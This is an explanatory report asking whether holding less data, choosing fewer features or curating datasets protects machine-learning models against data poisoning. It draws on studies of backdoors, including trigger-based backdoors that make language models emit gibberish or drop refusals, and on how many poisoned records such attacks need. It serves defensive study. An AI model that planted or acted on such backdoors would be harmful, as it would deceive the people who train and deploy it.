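# Data minimisation and curation as defences against data poisoning

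## What is data poisoning, and how could holding less data prevent it?

Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training data to change the behaviour of the model trained on it. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, so anyone who can change the examples can influence that behaviour. The first known poisoning attack dates from 2006 and misled a program that generated signatures for computer worms, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

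Data minimisation means collecting, using and keeping only the data that a stated purpose needs. It began as a privacy principle, though some official guidance also names it as a security measure. In principle, it could prevent poisoning because attackers cannot tamper with data that no one holds. Whether it works in practice depends on which data are removed, who could have altered them, and when.

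In this report, a poison is one training record that an attacker has inserted or altered. Honest data are the records that no attacker has touched, including those with ordinary mistakes.

### One dataset, from collection to retraining

*SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a survey of data minimisation in machine learning, uses a hospital as its running example. The hospital collects patient data through paper forms, online surveys and medical devices, and wants a model that predicts how likely each patient is to develop a certain disease. It lacks the resources to train and run the model, so a cloud provider does both. *SoK* focuses on privacy, but its example can also show where poisoned data could get in.

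During collection, the hospital accepts whatever its patients and their devices send, so people can poison the data without breaking into anything. A patient (a contributor) can give false answers. An outsider can submit records for a few hundred invented patients if the online survey does not check who is filling it in. The maker of a monitoring device (a supplier) could ship software that slightly shifts one reading.

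Then somebody labels the records, marking which patients went on to develop the disease. If the hospital's own clinicians do this, an outsider controls a record's contents but not its label. Vassilev and colleagues point out that malware detection often works this way. Anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, and antivirus signatures or other external methods supply the label. An attacker who can't control the labels needs a clean-label poison, one whose label looks correct to a human reviewer but whose contents mislead the model. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples to work, so controlling the labelling gives the defender some protection.

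Once data is stored, the danger comes from people with write access. An insider, or an outsider with stolen credentials, can edit legitimate records instead of adding new ones, so the number of records does not change.

The hospital's staff then select the data by merging fields, dropping duplicates and discarding records that look wrong. An insider who writes the rules for this step can leave a gap in them, and an outsider who knows the rules can write poisoned records that pass. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker roughly like this outsider, who can run publicly released data filters while preparing the text.

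The data go to the cloud provider for training, and the provider's staff could alter the records, the training code or the finished model. Vassilev and colleagues call tampering with the model itself "model poisoning" and treat it separately from data poisoning. Careful handling of the dataset does not prevent model poisoning.

When the hospital retrains the model with new patients' records, it repeats the collection stage, and this time the attacker can study a live model first. The documented real cases in the NIST taxonomy all happened during retraining, and in each one the attackers relied on the system updating itself from new submissions. Microsoft's Tay chatbot learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016, and users corrupted it in under 24 hours. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to Google's Gmail filter to shift what it counted as spam. On VirusTotal,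 a service that classifies suspicious files, someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family until the service misclassified it.

Large language models go through the same stages, but most of the contributors to their training data are strangers. Graf and colleagues study attackers who post comments on web pages they do not own, knowing that some of those pages will end up in a training set too large for people to read.

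### Three things a poisoner may want

Vassilev and colleagues classify poisoning attacks by aim. The least targeted kind, which they call availability poisoning, degrades the model's overall performance until people stop using it. In an early example, researchers trained a spam filter on spam emails that contained long sequences of words from legitimate mail. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and blocked more legitimate mail.

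A targeted error affects only a few chosen cases. Suppose someone wants the hospital's model to rate one patient as low-risk. If that person controls the labels, a handful of records resembling the patient's, all marked "no disease", may be enough.

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The first such attack, BadNets in 2017, worked on image classifiers. The attackers added a small patch to some of the training images and relabelled those images as a class of their choosing. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. A backdoor attacker needs access to both the training data, to plant the behaviour, and the live input, to trigger it. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require both.

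An attack meant to degrade a model's overall performance usually shows up in the standard accuracy figures, because the attacker wants a large drop in them. Targeted errors and backdoors can leave those figures unchanged. AIhub's *What is AI poisoning?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced 0.001% of a language model's training tokens (the word fragments it reads) with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to spread harmful medical errors, yet they scored as well as clean models on standard medical benchmarks. Intact accuracy therefore doesn't show that a defence works against targeted errors or backdoors.

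### Attempts outside the laboratory

There is limited evidence that deliberate poisoning attempts reach training data. Poison Fountain, which Futurism covered in January 2026, is a service for people who want to sabotage AI models. Website owners redirect AI companies' crawlers (the programs that collect web pages) to the service, which replies with text and code that read normally but contain deliberate errors. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, audited 322 of its documents by hand and found at least one defect in 68.0% of them, most often broken logic. They also searched Common Crawl, a public web archive from which developers build many training sets, and found 564 distinct documents from three addresses that Reddit users had disclosed. The archive contained output from both poisoning services and crawler traps. They report only one such page in FineWeb, a released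 training set filtered from that archive. The page came from Nepenthes, a trap that wastes crawlers' time with endless generated text, and dates from early 2025, before Poison Fountain existed. These findings do not establish that any model behaves differently as a result of such text.

Much of what is called poisoned training data is really about web retrieval, where a chatbot searches the web as it answers and repeats what it finds. A developer with a perfectly clean training set could still have this problem. The best-known case is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded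 training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) mentions "training data" in its title, but the NewsGuard passage it quotes refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data". *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), found much less of the problem. Their study tested four chatbots with 13 prompts, and UTS (2025) reports that 5% of responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. The researchers attributed such references to gaps in the available information rather than manipulation. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* recounts an experiment in which a writer put an invented ranking of hot-dog-eating journalists on a personal website. Leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later, which is almost certainly too fast for training, despite the post's title.

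### What "holding less" can mean

The best-known legal statement of data minimisation is Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation. It requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. Personal data covers anything that someone could link, directly or indirectly, to an identifiable individual, but it excludes a lot of data that a poisoner might use, such as a machine's temperature log.

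An organisation can hold less data in several ways, which affect an attacker differently. Vertical minimisation keeps less information about each record. In Staab and colleagues' hospital example, this could mean leaving out certain patient attributes, recording an age range instead of an exact age, or adding noise to some values. Horizontal minimisation keeps fewer records, so the hospital collects data on fewer patients but may know just as much about each. Retention limits set how long data may be stored before deletion. California's privacy statute explicitly requires retention to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose.

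Curation overlaps with all of these. It means choosing, cleaning and documenting the data used for training, and it can shrink a dataset even when privacy isn't the goal. Staab and colleagues warn that selecting a smaller training set from a larger database protects stored data only if the smaller set replaces the original. If a hospital trains on a curated extract and keeps the full archive, the model learns from less data, but the archive remains exposed. If the next training run draws on that archive, any tampered records will enter the training data.

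### Reading data and writing data

The link between data minimisation and poisoning is less obvious than it looks, because the privacy literature covers a different kind of attacker. Staab and colleagues distinguish six adversaries. The first obtains the raw training data during collection, and the second obtains the training records after preprocessing. The third and fourth intercept the data that patients later submit for a prediction, one before preprocessing and the other after. The fifth gets into the stored data, and the sixth has access to the trained model and tries to work out what it was trained on. All six want to learn something, so the measures of risk include how well an adversary can reconstruct a hidden attribute or link a record back to a person.

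A poisoner wants to change something and may not care what the honest records contain, so a measure that works well against snooping can do nothing to stop poisoning. For example, replacing exact ages with age ranges gives a snooper less information but doesn't hinder someone who plans to flip diagnoses.

Some privacy measures may even make poisoning harder to catch. In federated learning, patients' devices would train the model locally and send the hospital only the resulting updates. Staab and colleagues explain that this stops the collector from directly inspecting the training data, by design. The hospital therefore loses one chance to notice false records. Vassilev and colleagues describe how compromised participants can send malicious updates and poison the shared model. Deleting identifiers can cause a milder version of this problem. If the hospital no longer knows who submitted a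 record or through which form, it has lost part of the record's provenance (its origin and the changes made to it since), which makes poison harder to trace.

Differential privacy is an exception because it is a privacy technique that also protects integrity. It uses randomness to limit how much any single training record, including a poisoned one, can affect the result. Vassilev and colleagues include it among the proposed defences against targeted poisoning, but caution that it may lower accuracy. Staab and colleagues observe that differentially private training needs more data to reach a given accuracy, which conflicts with minimisation.

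### How less data could help anyway

Holding less data could still help, but only by affecting what an attacker can write. There are four plausible ways it could do this.

A model with fewer inputs gives an attacker fewer ways to manipulate it. An attacker may be able to set any field the model reads, and a backdoor's trigger has to appear in one of those fields. If a hospital's model never reads the free-text notes, a trigger phrase in the notes has no effect. The attacker can look for another field, so the protection depends heavily on how much freedom the attacker has to choose what goes in the remaining ones.

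Dropping a source removes one way for poisons to get in. If the hospital stops using the online survey, it keeps out every poison that would have come through the survey, including those nobody could have recognised. This looks like the most dependable of the four, because the defender does not have to tell poisons from honest data. However, the defender must still guess correctly which sources are exposed.

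Deleting records sooner leaves less time for someone to tamper with them. This helps against an insider or intruder who edits stored records between training runs, but hardly helps against an outsider who submits records that are already false. Vassilev and colleagues suggest access controls and integrity attestation (checks that would reveal whether data had changed), which also address tampering with stored records but don't require deleting anything.

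Finally, a small dataset is easier to inspect, whether by people or by software. The three annotators who checked Poison Fountain's output for Zhang and colleagues agreed closely about which documents were defective, at 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Six language models using the same criteria agreed with the human labels at only 0.16 to 0.57. The errors were apparently plain to people who read carefully, but nobody can read a web-scale dataset that way. (All 322 documents came from the poisoning service, so the exercise doesn't show how often the same readers would have wrongly flagged clean text.) Automatic checks can also become impractical as a dataset grows. Sanitisation methods try to remove suspected poisons before training. An early one tests whether accuracy falls when each record is added to the training set, so every extra record means more tests. Later methods need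 less computation.

### The weight of each poison

There is a serious argument on the other side. Training commonly means choosing the model's parameters $\theta$ to make its average error over the $N$ training records as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(\theta; z_i)$$

Here $\ell(\theta; z_i)$ is the model's error on record $z_i$. Each record has a weight of $1/N$ in the average, so a smaller $N$ increases the weight of every record, including the poisons. The outcome then depends on both the poison count $m$ (the number of poisons in the training set) and the poison rate $m/N$ (their share of the set).

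Suppose the hospital has 100,000 records, of which 20,000 came from the online survey, and an outsider has slipped 100 poisons into the survey. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic shows how differently "less data" can turn out:

| What the hospital does | Records | Poison count | Poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% |
| Keeps a random tenth of what it has | 10,000 | about 10 | about 0.1% |
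| Collects a tenth as much, while the outsider still submits 100 poisons | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| Drops the online survey | 80,000 | 0 | 0% |

The third row is the worrying one because collecting less data removes honest records that would have diluted the poisoned ones, without reducing the attacker's effort.

Repetition may add to this. If the hospital fixes the amount of training in advance, so that the model processes $T$ examples in total, it processes each record about $T/N$ times. Cutting the dataset to a tenth therefore means the model processes each remaining poisoned record ten times as often. Staab and colleagues raise this point about privacy, since repetition makes a model more likely to memorise its training examples. Repetition would probably also strengthen a poison, though the privacy result does not prove this.

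How alarming the table is depends on whether an attack's success is determined by the number of poisoned examples or by their share of the data. If the share matters, keeping a random tenth of the data achieves nothing, and collecting a tenth as much makes the hospital ten times more exposed. Graf and colleagues infer that the number matters, from an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of several sizes. If they are right, keeping a random tenth does help, and collecting less leaves the hospital no worse off than holding everything.

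## Does using fewer features make a model harder to poison?

Using fewer features can make a model harder to poison, but the case is strongest for linear models facing an attacker who can write anything into a record. For other models the results are mixed. The benefit also depends a good deal on how the defender chooses which features to drop, because poisoned data can distort that choice.

A feature is one of a model's inputs, such as a patient's age. Feature selection means choosing which features to keep, and Staab and colleagues classify it as a kind of vertical minimisation. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) gives the main theoretical argument that feature selection helps against poisoning.

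### How one poison can take over a linear model

A linear model multiplies each feature by a number and adds up the results. With $D$ features, a record's values form a list (a vector) $x$ of length $D$, the multipliers form a vector $\alpha$ of the same length, and the prediction is $\alpha^\top x$. The multipliers are the model's parameters, so removing a feature removes exactly one parameter.

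Linear regression measures the error on a record with label $y$ as $\frac{1}{2}(\alpha^\top x - y)^2$. Gradient descent, the usual training method, works out each record's gradient, which is the direction in which changing the parameters would increase that record's error fastest. It then moves the parameters a small step against the average of all the gradients, and repeats. The gradient for one record is

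$$\nabla \ell(\alpha; x, y) = (\alpha^\top x - y)\,x$$

The part in brackets is a single number, the model's error, so the gradient always lies along the record's own feature vector. An attacker who controls a record's features controls the line along which the record pushes the model. The label then determines how hard it pushes and in which direction along that line.

This is enough for a single poisoned record to take over an undefended model. Suppose the attacker wants training to end at parameters $\alpha$. The attacker adds up the gradients of the honest records at $\alpha$ and needs one more record whose gradient, $g$, cancels that sum. A record with features $x = g$ and label $y = \alpha^\top g - 1$ has this gradient, because the bracket then equals 1. With the gradients cancelled, $\alpha$ minimises the training error, so training ends there. The attack works for any number of honest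 records and any number of features. However, it may need unrealistic feature values, so a limit on the values a field accepts can block it.

(Hoang extends this result, and the theorem below, to logistic regression, the version of linear regression for yes-or-no labels. That part of the proof appears to have a gap. In logistic regression no single record can produce a gradient $g$ for which $\alpha^\top g$ is below about −0.28, so one poison cannot cancel every possible sum. Linear regression is enough to follow the argument.)

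### Why high dimensions favour the attacker

The obvious response is to replace the average with something that a few extreme gradients cannot dominate. Hoang analyses two such rules. The clipped mean shortens every gradient longer than some length $\Delta$ to exactly $\Delta$, keeps its direction, and then averages. The geometric median picks the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients $z_1, \dots, z_N$:

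$$\mathrm{GeoMed}(z_1, \dots, z_N) = \arg\min_{g} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert g - z_n \rVert$$

Each gradient pulls the geometric median towards itself with the same force, however far away the gradient is. If clean records outnumber poisoned ones, the attacker cannot move the median arbitrarily far.

The attacker only needs to balance the pull of the honest records at the chosen $\alpha$, because training stops wherever the combined gradient is zero. Under the geometric median, $P$ poisons can pull with a total force of at most $P$. If all $H$ honest records pulled in the same direction, their total force would be $H$, which the poisons could not balance. With many features, the honest records' total force is far less than $H$.

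Suppose that honest feature vectors are isotropic, meaning that they are equally likely to point in any direction. Two random directions in a plane often overlap substantially, but in $D$ dimensions the overlap between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about $1/\sqrt{D}$, or one part in a thousand when there are a million features. Honest gradients are then almost at right angles to each other and to the direction that training should take, so they mostly cancel out, whereas the gradients from poisoned records can all point the same way. Hoang estimates that each poisoned record can mislead the model $\sqrt{D}$ times as strongly as an honest record informs it.

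The theorem turns this into a threshold. The honest records' consistent pull is at most $12H/\sqrt{D}$, and if there are enough of them, random variation adds at most another $H/\sqrt{D}$. The poisons can balance the total when $P \geq 13H/\sqrt{D}$, or equivalently when

$$D \geq 169\,\frac{H^2}{P^2}$$

The theorem covers linear and logistic regression trained with the geometric median or with the clipped mean at any clipping length. It assumes that the honest feature vectors are isotropic, that there are at least 1,024 features, that $H$ is at least $6272\,D \ln D$, and that the attacker can freely choose the poisons' features and labels. For any target $\alpha$, with probability at least $1 - 2/D$ over the draw of the honest records, some set of $P$ poisons makes $\alpha$ a stationary point, where the combined gradient is zero and training stops. This holds however noisy the honest labels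 are.

With the geometric median, the poisons can be hard to spot. In linear regression, the attacker can draw feature vectors from the same distribution as the honest ones, so a reviewer who looked only at the features would see nothing unusual. The attacker then labels each vector with the target model's prediction. These poisons have no error at the target model, so their gradients there are all zero and keep the median at zero.

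### What the numbers mean

Hoang works through the case of one poison for every 100 honest records. Putting $H/P = 100$ into the threshold gives $D \geq 1.69$ million, and Hoang concludes that linear models with more than a few million parameters are "highly insecure" if they train on web-crawled data. But the other condition on $H$ is easy to overlook. For $D = 1.69$ million it requires

$$H \geq 6272 \times 1.69\times10^{6} \times \ln(1.69\times10^{6}) \approx 1.5 \times 10^{11}$$

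or about 150 billion honest records, along with 1.5 billion poisons. Hoang remarks that a smaller $H$ will do as long as $P \geq 728\sqrt{H \ln D}$. At the same ratio this still means about 76 billion honest records. (A factor of $\sqrt{2}$ also seems to have gone missing in that step, and restoring it cancels the saving.)

These figures make the theorem look irrelevant to ordinary datasets, but most of the excess comes from generous bounds in the proof. For the geometric median, the exact condition is that the honest pulls add up to a vector no longer than $P$. In noise-free linear regression with isotropic features, each pull has an average component of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi D)}$ in one shared direction and is otherwise random. The attacker therefore needs roughly

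$$P \geq \sqrt{H + \frac{2H^2}{\pi D}}$$

For 20,000 honest records, this gives:

| Features | Poisons needed | Poisons per 100 honest records |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 1,600 | 8 |
| 1,000 | about 520 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | about 210 | 1.1 |
| 100,000 | about 150 | 0.75 |

On this estimate, cutting 10,000 features to 100 means the attacker needs between seven and eight times as many poisons. Adding more features eventually stops helping the attacker, who always needs at least $\sqrt{H}$ poisons. In the earlier hospital example, 100 poisons among 99,900 honest records would be too few, however many features the model had, because $\sqrt{99{,}900}$ is about 316. These figures apply to an attacker who wants to dictate every parameter, and one who only wants to do some damage could manage with fewer poisons.

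### Where the argument is weaker

Hoang proves that a harmful stopping point exists, but not that training reaches it. With the geometric median, if honest labels contain no noise, every honest gradient is zero at the true parameters, so the true model is also a stopping point whenever honest records outnumber poisons. Where training ends could then depend on where it starts.

The clipped mean gives the defender less reason to hope that training will miss the attacker's target. In linear regression, clipping each gradient is equivalent to using a Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones. This loss is still convex (bowl-shaped), so any stopping point is a minimum, and gradient descent with small enough steps will move towards one. There may be several minima, so training might still miss the target, but the defender can't count on it. A penalty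 on large parameters, which many developers use anyway, would at least rule out the most extreme targets.

Real features are rarely isotropic. A patient's height, weight and waist measurement tend to rise together, so gradients from clean records share directions more often and cancel less. Counting columns overstates the attacker's advantage for such features, but may understate it for fields that are rarely filled in. If only one patient in ten thousand has a value in some field, very few clean records counteract a poison's effect there, though most of the harm would fall on patients who also have that value. Fields that are nearly always empty therefore seem good candidates for removal.

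The attacker must also control the features. Someone who can only flip labels must use genuine feature vectors, which point in all directions. Hoang estimates that this makes label flipping $\sqrt{D}$ times less harmful in high dimensions than poisoning with features the attacker chooses.

Hoang suspects that neural networks have a similar threshold, multiplied by the number of outputs or classes, but doesn't prove it. Hoang expects the true threshold to be higher, because a network's gradients are unlikely to be isotropic and there may be no record that produces the gradient an attacker wants.

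A more basic problem for data minimisation is that the theory depends on the number of parameters, and dropping inputs from a neural network barely changes that number. A network with 40 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, and one output has about 1.04 million weights. Dropping half of its inputs removes 20,000 of them, or about 2%. If the theory does carry over, it favours a smaller network, which a developer can build without collecting less data.

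### Simulated attacks on large and small models

Hoang also tested dimension reduction in simulations, using 5,000 honest records and averaging results over 10 random seeds. The full data had 5,000 features for linear regression and 1,000 for logistic regression. In the true model, the $k$-th feature had a weight of $1/\sqrt{k}$, so the features were in decreasing order of importance. Hoang trained models on only the first $d$ features.

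These experiments used different defences from the theorem's. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each gradient coordinate separately. The trimmed mean discards the $P$ most extreme values in each coordinate and averages the rest.

With poisons present, the error first fell as $d$ increased, because the model was gaining useful information. It then rose until the trained model was worse than one that had learned nothing. With the trimmed mean, two poisons among 5,002 records seriously damaged linear regression. The best model used fewer features as the number of poisons increased.

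The set-up behind the striking result for two poisons favoured the attacker. Hoang simulated gradient attacks, which insert harmful gradients straight into training instead of adding records to a dataset. At every step, the simulated attacker knew the true model and pushed the parameters directly away from it. Hoang treats this as equivalent to data poisoning because, in a linear model, some record can produce any given gradient. However, the attacker might need a different record at each step, whereas a poison in a stored dataset stays the same throughout training.

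As the number of features, $d$, approaches 5,000, linear regression has about as many parameters as records, which makes it extremely sensitive to any disturbance. Logistic regression overfitted (learned quirks of the training records that don't generalise) even without poisons, so poisoning accounts for only part of its rising error. The simulated defender also knew in advance which features were most important, which few real defenders do.

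Hoang found similar U-shaped error curves with at most 1% poisoning on MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), which each have 60,000 training images. These were also gradient attacks, and the defence was again the trimmed mean. In the setting with 60 poisons, every batch of 1,000 contained one poisoned gradient.

In the image experiments, though, every image kept all 784 pixels, and Hoang varied how many random combinations of those pixels the classifier used. With $d$ combinations, the classifier had $10d$ parameters. The curves are therefore evidence for using smaller models under attack, but the experiments didn't test whether holding less information about each image helps.

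### Better averaging as an alternative

*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) gives good reason to doubt the possibility, raised by Hoang, that in high dimensions no reasonable way of combining gradients would withstand poisoning. It compares methods by how far poisons can move the combined gradient from the average of the honest gradients. In the worst case, this distance grows with the square root of the number of parameters for the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median, but doesn't grow with the number of parameters for stronger methods.

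The stronger methods detect aligned poisons through the same alignment that makes them powerful. Poisons that all push the same way increase the spread of the gradients in that direction. The defender finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, discards those furthest out along it, and repeats until the remaining spread looks normal.

This should work in Hoang's linear setting if poisons are rare and honest records are plentiful. The average honest gradient there has length $\lVert \alpha - \beta \rVert$, where $\beta$ is the true model. The spread of honest gradients along any single direction is also about that size, regardless of the number of features. Only the total spread across all directions grows with $\sqrt{D}$. A method that limits the damage to a small fraction of the single-direction spread would therefore leave the combined gradient pointing roughly the right way.

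Finding the direction of greatest spread takes so much computing time for large models that developers have had to split long gradients into chunks and treat each one separately. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) showed that an attacker can poison every chunk a little, so that the total damage still grows with the square root of the number of parameters.

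Lee and colleagues address this with RandEigen, which uses a fast randomised procedure to estimate the direction of greatest spread. Its running time grows roughly in proportion to the amount of data. It was about 15 times faster than the earlier filtering method with 1,000 parameters and more than 300 times faster above 8,000. In their tests, it countered ten poisoning attacks, including Choudhary and colleagues' attack, and reduced accuracy by at most 2% when there was no attack.

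The theory behind RandEigen assumes that fewer than one in twelve gradients are corrupt, although the method still worked in tests with one in five. It also assumes that leaving out a small share of the honest gradients would barely change their average. Most of the tests involved federated learning, where attackers send gradients directly. Lee and colleagues caution that an attacker could stay within the limit at every step and still succeed.

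A defender who has the resources for this kind of averaging has less reason to cut features purely to prevent poisoning. Cutting features may still help a defender who relies on differential privacy, since Staab and colleagues note that differentially private training benefits from removing irrelevant features.

### Tests of ordinary feature reduction

Most organisations reduce features to save time or improve accuracy, using standard methods that take no account of attackers. In *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks*, Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026) tested whether these methods also help against poisoning. They trained five types of classifier on one malware dataset, with and without each of four reduction methods. The dataset had more than 11,000 samples, over 260 features and 16 classes.

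The label-flipping attack changed 5% or 15% of the training labels, choosing samples near the boundary between classes. The backdoor attack added 0.01 to every odd-numbered feature in 20% of the training samples and relabelled those samples as a target class. At test time, it added the same trigger to every sample.

The benefit depended on the classifier:

| Classifier | Effect of feature reduction on accuracy lost to poisoning |
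|---|---|
| Support vector machine | All four methods reduced the loss |
| Neural network | All four methods reduced the loss moderately |
| Decision tree | Marginal effect, mostly positive |
| k-nearest neighbours | Marginal effect |
| Random forest | Some methods reduced the loss and others increased it |

For random forests, selecting features by how much accuracy falls when their values are shuffled reduced the loss from poisoning, while selecting them by how much each feature reveals about the class on its own increased it. No selection method helped every classifier against every attack.

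Meymani and Razavi-Far's scoring method can make feature reduction look more effective than it is. Their score is the accuracy lost to an attack before feature reduction minus the accuracy lost after it. Suppose a model scores 90% on clean data and 80% under attack, and removing features lowers these to 70% and 65%. The score is positive because the loss shrinks from 10 points to 5, even though accuracy under attack has fallen from 80% to 65%.

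These attacks are also weak tests of the strongest arguments for using fewer features. Hoang attributes the danger to the attacker's control over feature values, which label flipping doesn't provide. A trigger spread across half of the features will survive almost any feature selection, whereas selection could remove a trigger confined to a single field.

One of the four methods, principal component analysis, isn't really minimisation either. It combines all the original features into a smaller number of new ones, so the organisation must still collect every field, and an attacker can still use any of them to influence the model.

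Which features are removed may matter more than how many. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) reports that, in an experiment on MNIST, the dominant pattern in a poisoned network (its top eigenvector) differed sharply from that of a clean one. Blurring the parts of each image that this pattern picked out defeated the poison in 86.8% of tests. The authors suggest that deleting the pattern would take less computation and be about as effective. They acknowledge that success on MNIST, an easy test, doesn't guarantee success on more realistic data.

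### When poisons decide which features stay

Feature selection usually relies on the training data, so an attacker who poisons that data may be able to influence which features are chosen. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues tested this in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (2015), using three methods that rank or select features while fitting a linear model. LASSO sets many of the model's weights to exactly zero, which drops the corresponding features. Ridge regression shrinks the weights but generally keeps them all, and the elastic net combines LASSO and ridge.

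Xiao and colleagues trained models to recognise malicious PDF files from the number of times each of 114 keywords appeared. They trained on 300 files, tested on 5,000 others, and averaged the results over five random samples. To make each poisoned example, they repeatedly adjusted its keyword counts in the direction that most increased the model's error.

When poisoned files made up 20% of the training set (75 added to the original 300), LASSO's error rose from 2% to 20%. Ridge regression and the elastic net did only slightly better. Copying random files and flipping their labels did far less harm. The attack worked about as well when the attacker had no access to the training files and used a separate sample from the same source.

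LASSO's choice of features became close to random much sooner, with less than 5% poisoned files (no more than 15 here). Xiao and colleagues measured this by comparing the top 30 features before and after the attack and correcting for chance. Two random sets of 30 keywords out of 114 would share about eight, and the clean and poisoned selections shared only slightly more.

Ridge regression's ranking was more stable. Xiao and colleagues suggest this is because it spreads its weights across more features, so each training record has less influence over any of them. They conclude that methods which select fewer features are easier to poison, which is the opposite of what a defender would hope for from minimisation.

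The evidence for that conclusion is uneven. The rankings differed clearly between methods, but the error rates differed only slightly. The poisoning also corrupted both the weights and the feature selection, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the extra error came from choosing the wrong features.

Xiao and colleagues also describe but do not test a subtler attack, in which the attacker steers the selection towards features that are easy to fake, and later disguises malware by changing those features. The model's accuracy on ordinary inputs might barely fall. Meymani and Razavi-Far also fitted their reduction methods to the training data, so poisons could have affected which features were kept. This may be one reason for their uneven results.

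The natural defence is to choose features without using untrusted records. A hospital's clinicians could list the relevant fields before any data arrive, or analysts could select features using a small set of records that staff had collected and checked themselves, then fix that list and train on the wider dataset. Xiao and colleagues happened to use a mild version of this in their experiment. They took the 114 keywords from 1,000 earlier files that their simulated attacker never touched, so poisoned files could not add keywords to the list.

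Either approach may make the model somewhat less accurate, because clinicians may overlook a useful field and a small trusted sample gives unreliable feature rankings. Poisoned data can still distort the weights of the features that remain. Xiao and colleagues call for selection algorithms that anticipate an attacker, which would let developers keep using all their data to choose features.

Choosing features in advance lets the defender consider who can write to each field, which a ranking based on predictive value leaves out. An answer from an open online survey might predict a disease slightly better than a blood test from the hospital's own laboratory. But anyone can fill in the survey, so a defender worried about poisoning may still prefer the blood test.

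## Does training on fewer records help, or does each poisoned record count for more?

For backdoors in language models, the number of poisoned records seems to matter far more than their share of the data. If so, discarding a random part of a poisoned dataset weakens the attack, while collecting less clean data makes little difference. However, the main evidence comes from models trained without defences. Attacks meant to degrade a model's overall performance seem to depend on the proportion of poisoned records, and the defences with the strongest guarantees need plenty of data.

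### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment on this question, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained language models (trained them from scratch on general text) with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for making good use of computing power. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. In each of these eight set-ups, they planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned records and repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

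The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned record contained the opening of an ordinary document, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. Souly and colleagues counted the backdoor as working if perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable a text is to a language model, rose by more than 50.

With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so a twentyfold difference in poison rate had almost no effect.

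Most of these comparisons change the model and the dataset together, which makes the effect of dataset size hard to isolate. Larger models learn from fewer examples, and this could hide some dilution of the poison by clean data. The runs at half and double the usual data are more useful here because they keep the model the same. Attack success was also similar in these runs, but they cover only a fourfold range of dataset sizes.

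### A hundred times more clean data

The fine-tuning experiments cover a much wider range of dataset sizes. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, usually to shape how a model responds to requests. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 records barely changed how many poisoned records the attack needed. They found the same with GPT-3.5-turbo. When the backdoor was a switch from English to German, 50 to 90 poisoned records made the attack succeed more than 80% of the time in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 records.

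They then searched for a formula that fits the Llama results, with $\beta$ poisons in a dataset of $n$ records:

$$\text{success rate} \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

For a fixed success rate, the required number of poisons grows with $\log \log n$, which is extremely slow. Going from 1,000 records to 100,000 adds between three and four poisons. In reverse, a developer who collects a hundredth as much data saves the attacker three or four poisons. That is reassuring for the hospital that collects a tenth as much data while an outsider still submits 100 poisons. (Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit about as well.)

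The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model, made a bigger difference. With 1,000 records, cutting the learning rate sixteenfold raised the number of poisoned records needed for 80% success on GPT-3.5-turbo from 20 to 90.

These fine-tuning runs went through the data only once, so they don't resolve the earlier concern about repeating each poisoned record more often when the dataset is smaller.

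### Clean data that comes afterwards

Training on clean data after the poisons weakened the backdoor, although mixing clean data in with them did little. Souly and colleagues planted the language-switching backdoor in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor's success rate declined slowly, and the speed depended on how they had spread the poisons across training. In the Llama experiments, when all the poisons came at the start, training on 100,000 clean records brought the success rate close to zero.

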